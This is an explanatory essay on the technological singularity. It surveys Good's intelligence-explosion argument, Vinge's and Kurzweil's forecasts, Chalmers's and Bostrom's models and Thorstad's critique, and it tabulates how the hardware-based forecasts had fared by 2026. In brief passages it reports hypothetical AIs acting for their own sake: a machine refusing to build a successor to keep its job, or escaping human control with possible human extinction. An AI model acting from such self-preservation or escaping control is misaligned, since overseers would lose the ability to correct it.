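# The technological singularity: will AI bring it about, and would it replace human intelligence?

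## What is the singularity supposed to be?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) drives technical change too fast for humans to understand or control. In the usual account, people build a machine that matches them at intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so the machine helps to design a better one, which helps to design its own successor. Each round takes less time than the last, and the machines eventually become far more intelligent than humans.

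Mathematicians, novelists, inventors and AI researchers have described versions of the singularity since the middle of the twentieth century, and they have meant different things by it. Some mean that technology keeps advancing faster. Others mean that nobody can predict what will happen after a certain event, or that machines that design machines will set off a runaway process. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the rest, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

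### Where the idea comes from

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in a long obituary that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The only record of the conversation is this one sentence, in Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Either man could have chosen the word, which in mathematics means a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by shooting off to infinity.

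The idea of such machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton only a few per cent more than that. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. This would lead to an "explosive" development in science, meaning progress far faster than any science had seen. His guess for the date was 1978. He thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, but if it did, the hope of an explosion would rest on specially bred human geniuses.

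Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea of a singularity its classic form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

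Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reprints an interview in which he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a panel in 1982, and a passage from his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. The column compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Part of his complaint was that this made fiction harder to write. He wrote that anyone who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

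Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." He discussed Ulam's sentence, but von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, while Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. AI was only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, along with computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that person and computer count as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the human brain.

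The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Vinge had described an event rather than a period. Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives more prominence to a merger of people and machines. In a passage quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of the book, he predicts that around 2045 brain–computer interfaces will add layers of virtual neurons to the human cortex.

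### Three claims under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky grew tired of hearing the singularity discussed as a single doctrine. He sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The school of accelerating change, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, holds that people mistakenly expect about as much change in the future as they remember from the past. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil calls this the "intuitive linear" view and explains that even experts fall into it because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. Advances in technology speed up later advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future. The strong version of the school's claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, which would let a forecaster say with fair precision when a given technology, including AI,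 will arrive.

Vinge belongs to the event horizon school, named after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and this school argues that better minds would make a future different in kind from the present. According to the strong version, nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being at least that smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. Vinge chose the word "singularity" for this unpredictability, not for infinite growth. Elon University's profile of Vinge quotes him as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The metaphor's meaning has since shifted. In 2025 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who both run AI companies, claimed that the world had reached or passed the event horizon. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician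 Sergiu Klainerman (2026) interprets this as a claim about a point of no return.

The intelligence explosion is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky lists himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky compares the strong version of the idea to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission sets off, on average, less than one further fission and runs away if it sets off more than one. On this view, if each improvement in intelligence triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, progress speeds up from the pace of human neurons to that of transistors and reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

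Yudkowsky's main observation is that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extrapolates Moore's law, the observed doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to describe the year 2099, and machines become smarter than people before then. If Vinge's strong claim is right, the forecaster cannot justify extrapolating past the date when that happens. If Good's is right, the forecast is too low after that date, because the historical trend reflects how fast human engineers improved chips, and machines would by then be doing the engineering.

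The strong horizon claim also conflicts with the strong explosion claim, since a rapid climb to the limits of physics is itself a prediction about what happens after smarter minds appear. Of the three strong claims, absolute unpredictability is the hardest to defend. Yudkowsky illustrates it with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that to know where it will move, you must play at its level. But a weak player who cannot predict any of its moves can still safely bet that it will win. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, taken from an online debate about Vinge's essay, one contributor made a similar point, that people might stand to such minds as ants stand to people and still draw simple, correct conclusions about how they will behave. The bet on Deep Blue is safe, though, because everyone knows it is built to win at chess. An observer who did not know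 what a superintelligent machine was built to do could expect it to succeed but have little idea what it was trying to achieve.

Vinge did not hold to the absolute version, since his essay makes many guesses about the world after the singularity. His arguments also show how the modest claims fit together. He used the steady improvement of hardware to date the event (he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030), Good's loop to explain the runaway, and the horizon only to describe what lies beyond. Kurzweil borrows from Good too, and a question-and-answer page about *The Singularity Is Near* describes nonbiological intelligence improving its own design in ever faster cycles. Because both writers combine arguments from different schools, the three schools are more useful for sorting arguments than for sorting people.

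Different definitions of the singularity call for different evidence. A chart of chip performance is relevant to accelerating change, but it is relevant to an intelligence explosion only if hardware limits machine intelligence or if the machines themselves improve the hardware. Measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research are directly relevant to an intelligence explosion. Neither kind of evidence shows how far ahead people can predict the future.

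### What the terms mean

Human-level AI is a system about as good as people at most intellectual tasks. The definition is limited to "most" tasks because machines do not match people evenly. Vinge wrote in 1993 that chess programs already beat almost all humans. At the time, computers could do very little else at that standard.

Superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all domains. Vinge distinguished two ways to reach it. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at enormous speed, which would probably not produce any human insight even after a thousand years of dog time. Speed alone would still be a large advantage, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers could do years of planning in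 a few minutes of their time.

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI helps to build its more capable successor. Klainerman points out that the phrase covers a wide range of systems. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, improved its play inside a learning framework that people had fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming problems. AlphaEvolve proposes better algorithms, including some for training the language model it runs on. Klainerman argues that none of this comes close to the singularity scenario, which in his view requires a system that keeps improving without human intervention, given only computing resources, power and data. That is a fair description of the end point. But people could leave the loop gradually, and it might speed up a good deal while they are still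 part of it, so the term is more useful in its wider sense, with or without people in the loop.

The loop has two main inputs, compute and software progress. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, counted in elementary operations such as single multiplications. Software progress means getting more capability from the same compute through better algorithms, data and training methods. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought divides the loop into three, in which AI improves software, chip design and chip production. Forethought expects software to be automated first, because each round of improvement needs only a newly trained model, and chip production last, because it requires building new factories. An explosion driven by software alone could therefore start on existing hardware, while one that needed all three loops would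 have to wait for construction.

### How fast is "explosive"?

Linear growth adds the same amount in each equal period of time. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so the doubling time stays constant. Writers on the singularity often use "exponential" loosely to mean "very fast". In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after five years.

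| Year | Linear (adds 1 every 5 years) | Exponential (doubles every 5 years) | Faster than exponential (each doubling takes half as long as the one before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 9.375 | 2.88 | 3.67 | 16 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 50 | 11 | 1,024 | – |

Someone who measured only in year 0 and year 5 could not tell which of the three growth patterns was under way. In the last column, the doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on. These times add up to 10 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 10. The formula is 10/(10 − t), where t is the year, and at t = 10 it divides by zero. This is a mathematical singularity, a finite date at which a quantity in a growth model goes to infinity. No real machine can reach infinity, so a model that predicts it must stop describing the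 world at some earlier point.

An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so it gives no date for a singularity. If a quantity doubles every five years, it does so in year 50 just as in year 0, and no point on the curve is special. A forecaster who extrapolates an exponential has to get the date from something else, usually a threshold such as the estimated computing power of a human brain. Some kinds of faster-than-exponential growth never reach infinity either. Suppose the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long and the fourth a quarter as long. The times add up without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date, although it still outgrows any exponential.

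Good's argument does not require infinite growth. Machine intelligence could increase rapidly for a few years, level off at some physical limit, and still end up far above the human level.

### Surpassing and replacing

Much writing on the singularity blurs the question of whether machines will surpass human intelligence with the question of whether they will replace it. The first concerns what machines can do, while the second concerns whether people will go on making the decisions and doing intellectual work of their own, and in the worst case whether they will survive. Klainerman notes that AlphaZero vastly outplays the engineers who built it, and asks whether that makes it more intelligent than they are. He then asks whether a machine that solves problems which defeated generations of mathematicians makes mathematicians obsolete. He thinks not, since proving theorems is only part of what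 they do.

The founders of the idea agreed that machines could surpass people but disagreed about what would happen to people afterward. In 1962, Good pictured human scientists playing a lesser role while low-grade robots still took orders from people. Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more remain a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. Kurzweil, in *Reinventing humanity*, expected people to merge with their machines until the distinction disappeared, leaving no separate group of humans to replace. Knowing whether AI will bring about the singularity therefore does not settle whether it would replace human intelligence. Even without a singularity, employers can hand a great deal of human work to machines that never surpass people in every area.

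## How does the argument for it run?

Most defences of the singularity start from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In numbered steps it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, for many rounds, without the gains petering out.
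5. Machine intelligence would therefore explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left out only the fourth step. He thought the conclusion would follow "unquestionably" from the third. His earlier version of the argument, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), omits the same step. There he wrote that an explosion "will clearly occur" once a machine is good enough to design a better one.

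The first three steps establish only one round of improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies the reasoning for the next. People designed the first machine, and it is better than people at designing machines, so it should be able to design one better than itself. The same applies to every later machine. But this guarantees only that each machine improves on its maker by some amount. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent gain that leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If the gains keep halving, every machine is better than the one before, but none is more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Good's conclusion requires the gains to hold up over many rounds without the rounds getting much longer.

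Good answered two objections, but both concern whether the loop would start at all. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good thought such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

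### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that a critic would have to say which premise is false. In his notation, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

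1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each line is also qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. The timing is loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it better than even odds of arriving before 2100.

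Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behaviour. A successful emulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent could answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers admits that every path to AI had so far turned out harder than its pioneers expected. Still, both arguments make it hard to claim that human-level AI is impossible, though neither helps much in predicting when it might arrive. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether such a machine would be conscious.

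The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible, because engineers can improve the program or the learning algorithm, or run the process for longer. To reject the premise, a critic would have to accept quite a coincidence, either that humans happen to be near a peak of possible intelligence or that the human ability to create intelligence stops exactly at the human level.

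The third premise supplies the step missing from Good's argument. Chalmers numbers the machines AI₁, AI₂ and so on, and argues that each can create a successor that is better by at least a fixed margin. If the margin is a ratio, the machines will pass any chosen multiple of human intelligence after enough generations. For example, if superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence and each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough. The argument therefore requires less than it first appears to, because the improvements do not have to continue forever.

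Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured in a machine. Chalmers answers that the argument needs only an ability that machines can use to create other machines with more of it. Programming is an example, because a program that is better at programming can write one that is better still. If other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rise along with programming, they will also grow explosively.

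He also lists ways the argument might fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling not far above the human level, people might be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or each gain in intelligence might lead to a smaller next gain. He calls these structural obstacles and considers diminishing returns the most serious. There might also be a correlation obstacle, where programming ability rises sharply but the ability to solve scientific or social problems barely improves.

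He worried most that people or machines might be able to go further but not do so. Energy could run short, governments could ban the work, or an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was against its own interests. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to stop AI+, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

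### Proportionality put to the test

Chalmers calls the assumption behind the third premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He defends it briefly, saying he suspects that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would, if anything, lead to a larger gain in the next generation, because small differences between human designers have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

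The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the Turing example is too weak to support the thesis. It is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and nobody denies that the thesis can hold at one moment. It is also unclear whether the example concerns intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Thorstad also doubts that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, or that Turing's machines had any design ability at all. The last doubt is hard to answer, because a self-improvement loop needs machines that can design other machines, and the first computers designed nothing.

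The thesis also leaves out how much work each improvement takes. Suppose that a design team makes its first 10 per cent improvement in a year, and that the resulting system takes over and works 10 per cent faster. The next 10 per cent improvement takes twice as much work, and the amount doubles again at every step after that. The system needs about 1.8 years to do what would have taken the team two. Its successor needs 3.3 years. The tenth improvement takes 217 years, and the resulting system is only 2.6 times as good a designer as the original team. There is no explosion, even though every system in the series can build a successor that is 10 per cent better, as the proportionality thesis requires.

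The outcome is very sensitive to how fast the cost rises. The table shows the same loop with three different rates.

| Rise in effort from one 10% improvement to the next | Time for the 2nd improvement | Time for the 10th | Time for all 49 (about 100-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 years | 0.66 years | about 20 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 1 year | 49 years |
| 100% (cost doubles) | 1.8 years | 217 years | about 6 trillion years |

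A 10 per cent rise in difficulty exactly cancels the extra ability, and growth is exponential. If difficulty rises more slowly, the loop speeds up.

The number of designers matters as well as their quality. If each generation also had twice as many copies of the system as the last, or ran twice as fast, the loop would not slow down even if each improvement took twice as much work as the one before. The second improvement would take about 11 months. Chalmers relies on fast hardware to argue that AI++ would come soon after AI+. He also describes a "speed explosion", in which chip designers run on the chips they design. If speed doubles after every two years of work as the designers experience it, each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. He notes that the laws of physics would cut the series short. Speed and extra copies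 can therefore make up for much added difficulty, if someone supplies the chips and power to run them.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put effort and difficulty into a single formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. Suppose a machine does all its own design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of change is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to I, the rate of change is proportional to I², and the formula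 gives a mathematical singularity.

In Bostrom's own model, recalcitrance falls in this way. As Thorstad reports it, Bostrom first imagines a roughly constant human effort that doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, about the rate he thought Moore's law and better software had achieved together. Steady doubling under constant effort means that each further unit of intelligence takes less effort than the last. Once the machine begins to contribute, its intelligence in the model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18, assuming that people keep up their effort and the machine starts out by matching it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Thorstad reports that Bostrom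 considers a moderate or fast takeoff highly likely.

Thorstad thinks the model is wrong about history in two ways. Computer hardware did double at regular intervals, but that does not mean machines became twice as intelligent each time. The research effort was not constant either, since a doubling in 2014 took about eighteen times as much as in 1971. Both corrections raise recalcitrance, and Thorstad argues that with rising recalcitrance Bostrom's formula would not even produce exponential growth.

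Bostrom also gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance in the future. The first working brain emulation might be easy to streamline, a machine could absorb a whole library, and more hardware could make it faster or more numerous. Thorstad finds all of this plausible but sees nothing in it that would sustain growth for long. Bostrom adds that one clever software insight might be enough, or that machines might start to improve rapidly once their general reasoning passes some threshold. Thorstad thinks these possibilities only restate the hope of an explosion. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* similarly argued that the gains from unused hardware and unread text can happen only once and had probably happened already, so Bostrom's case had to rest on a huge increase in optimization power. But if the machine's effort grows only in proportion to its intelligence, growth is no faster than exponential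 unless recalcitrance also falls.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that artificial agents will improve their own general intelligence, that this intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that the growth will last until it causes a fundamental break in human history, with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the predicted growth. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years, which is still slow by the standards of Bostrom's model.

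The first of his five reasons is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth is common, but it often levels off. World population grew so fast for part of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model extrapolated it to infinity by 2026. Thorstad contrasts this with a 2019 United Nations projection that population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100. A defender of the hypothesis therefore has to show both that growth is accelerating and that it will keep accelerating across many orders of magnitude.

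Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, so even a better angler is left with the harder ones. He concedes that machines would be better than people at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, but argues that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

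The third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Self-improvement depends on software, chips, factories and energy, and one slow component could hold up the loop. This is a good reason to doubt an explosion that takes days, but a weaker reason to doubt one that takes decades, because people and machines would have time to work on the bottlenecks. The fourth reason is physical constraints, such as heat and the size of atoms. These mean that growth must end somewhere, but the limit could be far above the human level.

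The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

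That comparison does show that we can't infer growth in intelligence directly from growth in hardware. The evidence from games is weaker, because it depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had noticed that his own argument also depends on the scale. If it works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. Thorstad is right to ask what a thousandfold increase in intelligence would mean, but the same question applies to his claim that the gains have been linear.

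### Whether research can outrun difficulty

A footnote in Thorstad's paper points to a gap in his second reason. Diminishing returns, he writes, affect how much progress a fixed amount of research produces, but do not limit how much research machines might supply. A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post about the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds an objection on this. Even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, progress can accelerate if the research output of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty. Investment could keep lowering the price of a year of research work, which would pay for more research and lower the price again. The commenter thinks this could raise machine intelligence rapidly, but accepts that it does not establish that machines would become orders of magnitude smarter than people. Even so, the commenter argues,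 AI would do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than humans, which might matter just as much in practice. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns.

The same commenter questions whether the hypothesis is extraordinary. Some analyses of economic history find that growth has been faster than exponential over the very long run, so expecting that pattern to continue is not outlandish. But the population forecast for 2026 also extended a pattern of that kind, which broke soon afterwards. Long-run economic history may justify a less sceptical starting point than Thorstad's, but it cannot show that the research loop will keep going.

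Another participant asked why the growth had to be sustained, since a few days of it might be enough. A defender of the paper answered that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but did not amount to a break in history. The reply was that the break comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents on Earth, whatever happens next. The two sides have different thresholds in mind. In the worked example, a system that starts level with the best human designers passes them in one round but needs 49 rounds to become a hundred times better. AI would therefore need little sustained growth to surpass people modestly, but a great deal to surpass them by as much as a human surpasses a mouse.

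In a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* (2025), Thorstad stood by his definition. Some people had told him that they never claimed growth would accelerate, or that machines would end up orders of magnitude ahead. He regards this "weak singularity hypothesis" as a retreat to a different claim, which needs its own discussion. Others had sympathised and moved on to arguments about AI risk that do not require an explosion. He acknowledged that there are counter-models, mentioning the research group Epoch AI and people at the funder Open Philanthropy, but said that he had met the other responses more often. He would not forecast the course of AI himself, and he warned fellow sceptics against declaring that AI will never do something, because some had been proved wrong within six months.

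Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, but softened this to "undersupported" in the abstract of the published version. He still maintains in the published text that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. His five reasons make a better case for "undersupported", because they show how much Chalmers and Bostrom left unproved but do not show that improvement must stall before machines are far ahead of people.

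Thorstad is willing to grant something close to Chalmers's first premise, and his paper barely challenges the second. The argument therefore depends mainly on sustained returns to self-improvement, where each round of improvement must add enough research capacity to achieve the next, harder one. Neither the definition of an ultraintelligent machine nor Turing's example can establish that, because it depends on how quickly the difficulty and the capacity grow. Chalmers had called the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption in the case for the third premise. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on this thesis.

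## How did forecasts come to rest on Moore's law, and how have they fared?

Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive. Forecasters who wanted a more precise date estimated how many calculations a brain performs each second, then extrapolated the fall in computing prices to find when a cheap machine could perform as many. They expected human-level AI at about that time.

Forecasters based their projections on Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later chairman of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Smaller transistors also ran faster, because the electrons had less far to travel, so Kurzweil reckoned that computing power quadrupled each time the number of transistors doubled. IBM's head of basic science called the law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Because it is an observation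 about one industry, forecasters still need to link the number of transistors to intelligence.

### Moravec's retina

In the early 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec was writing programs that let computers see in three dimensions, but the machines were far too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he disagreed and estimated the brain at about 10¹² (a trillion) operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do. But the price of a transistor had fallen from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970, which suggested that the gap would close.

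In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec started from the retina because scientists understood its job fairly well. He estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to match the retina's detection of edges and motion. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain, and projected from the price trend that a $10,000 computer would reach this speed by 2020 or 2030.

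In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) revised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. The retina makes about a million detections ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This is ten times his old estimate because he now scaled by volume, and neurons are larger in the brain than in the retina. Computer prices had begun to fall faster, so he still expected a $1,000 computer to reach the higher target by about 2030. In a paper carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he expected the hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s. Nobody knew whether the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina, but both estimates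 assume that it does.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil turned the price trend into a general theory of technology. His law of accelerating returns holds that each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, and that success attracts money, which speeds up progress further. As evidence, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

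Moore's law covers only the last part of this curve. Kurzweil calls the integrated circuit the fifth "paradigm" of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off before a new one replaces it. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to continue the trend.

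*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, puts the theory into equations. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

In Kurzweil's model, more knowledge gives faster computers, which add to knowledge more quickly. Combining the equations gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, which produces "double exponential" growth. This is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. The equations assume that a unit of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, so they do not account for Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find.

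### From one brain to 2045

Kurzweil used the following figures to calculate his two best-known dates. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, reconstructed steps 4 to 6 from Kurzweil's book in its *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

1. A brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
2. $1,000 will buy that much computing by about 2020.
3. Brain scanning will provide effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. With hardware and software both in place, a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, meaning that people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human.
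4. All human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second (10¹⁰ people times 10¹⁶).
5. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new machines will match all human brains.
6. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. Each year's new machines will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and Kurzweil sets the singularity at 2045.

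Estimates of the figure in step 1 vary. In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he had estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶, based on working models of brain regions, and he used the top of the range to be cautious. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹. He argued that even large errors would shift the dates by only a few years, and if computing power doubles every year, an error of a factor of 100 does shift them by less than seven. But the dates are very sensitive to the doubling time, because every delay is twice as long if computing power doubles every two years instead.

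The step from the early 2030s to 2045 is the weakest. It requires the price of computing to fall a billionfold in about 14 years, halving every five or six months. Under Kurzweil's own formula, the price falls more slowly. The appendix puts 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 at around 2049, and the formula gives about 40 times less for 2045. The appendix also puts step 2 at around 2023, whereas *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) gave 2020.

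AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil's argument gives no reason for the singularity to wait until machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil rejects the early 2030s as the date because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. But if the machines could really think, doubling the world's total thinking capacity every year would surely be a profound change. If they could not, a billion times as much computing would not obviously help.

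### The forecasts in late 2026

The table also includes the dates Good and Vinge gave. In his 2024 sequel, Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI by the end of this decade and the singularity by 2045.

| Forecast | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good (1962): ultraintelligent machine around 1978 | Missed |
| Good (1965): more likely than not in the twentieth century | Missed |
| Moravec (1988): human-level intelligence on supercomputers by 2010 | Missed, although the hardware existed |
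| Moravec (1988): 10¹³ operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Met early; a $699 graphics card reached it in 2017 |
| Moravec (1998): 10¹⁴ for $1,000 by about 2030 | Open, and close |
| Moravec (1998): human-level AI by 2040 | Open |
| Vinge (1993): means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Date passed in 2023 without superhuman intelligence; whether the means existed is disputed |
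| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil (2005): supercomputer with 10¹⁶ by about 2010 | Met a year late, by Japan's K computer |
| Kurzweil (2005): 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by about 2020 | Missed |
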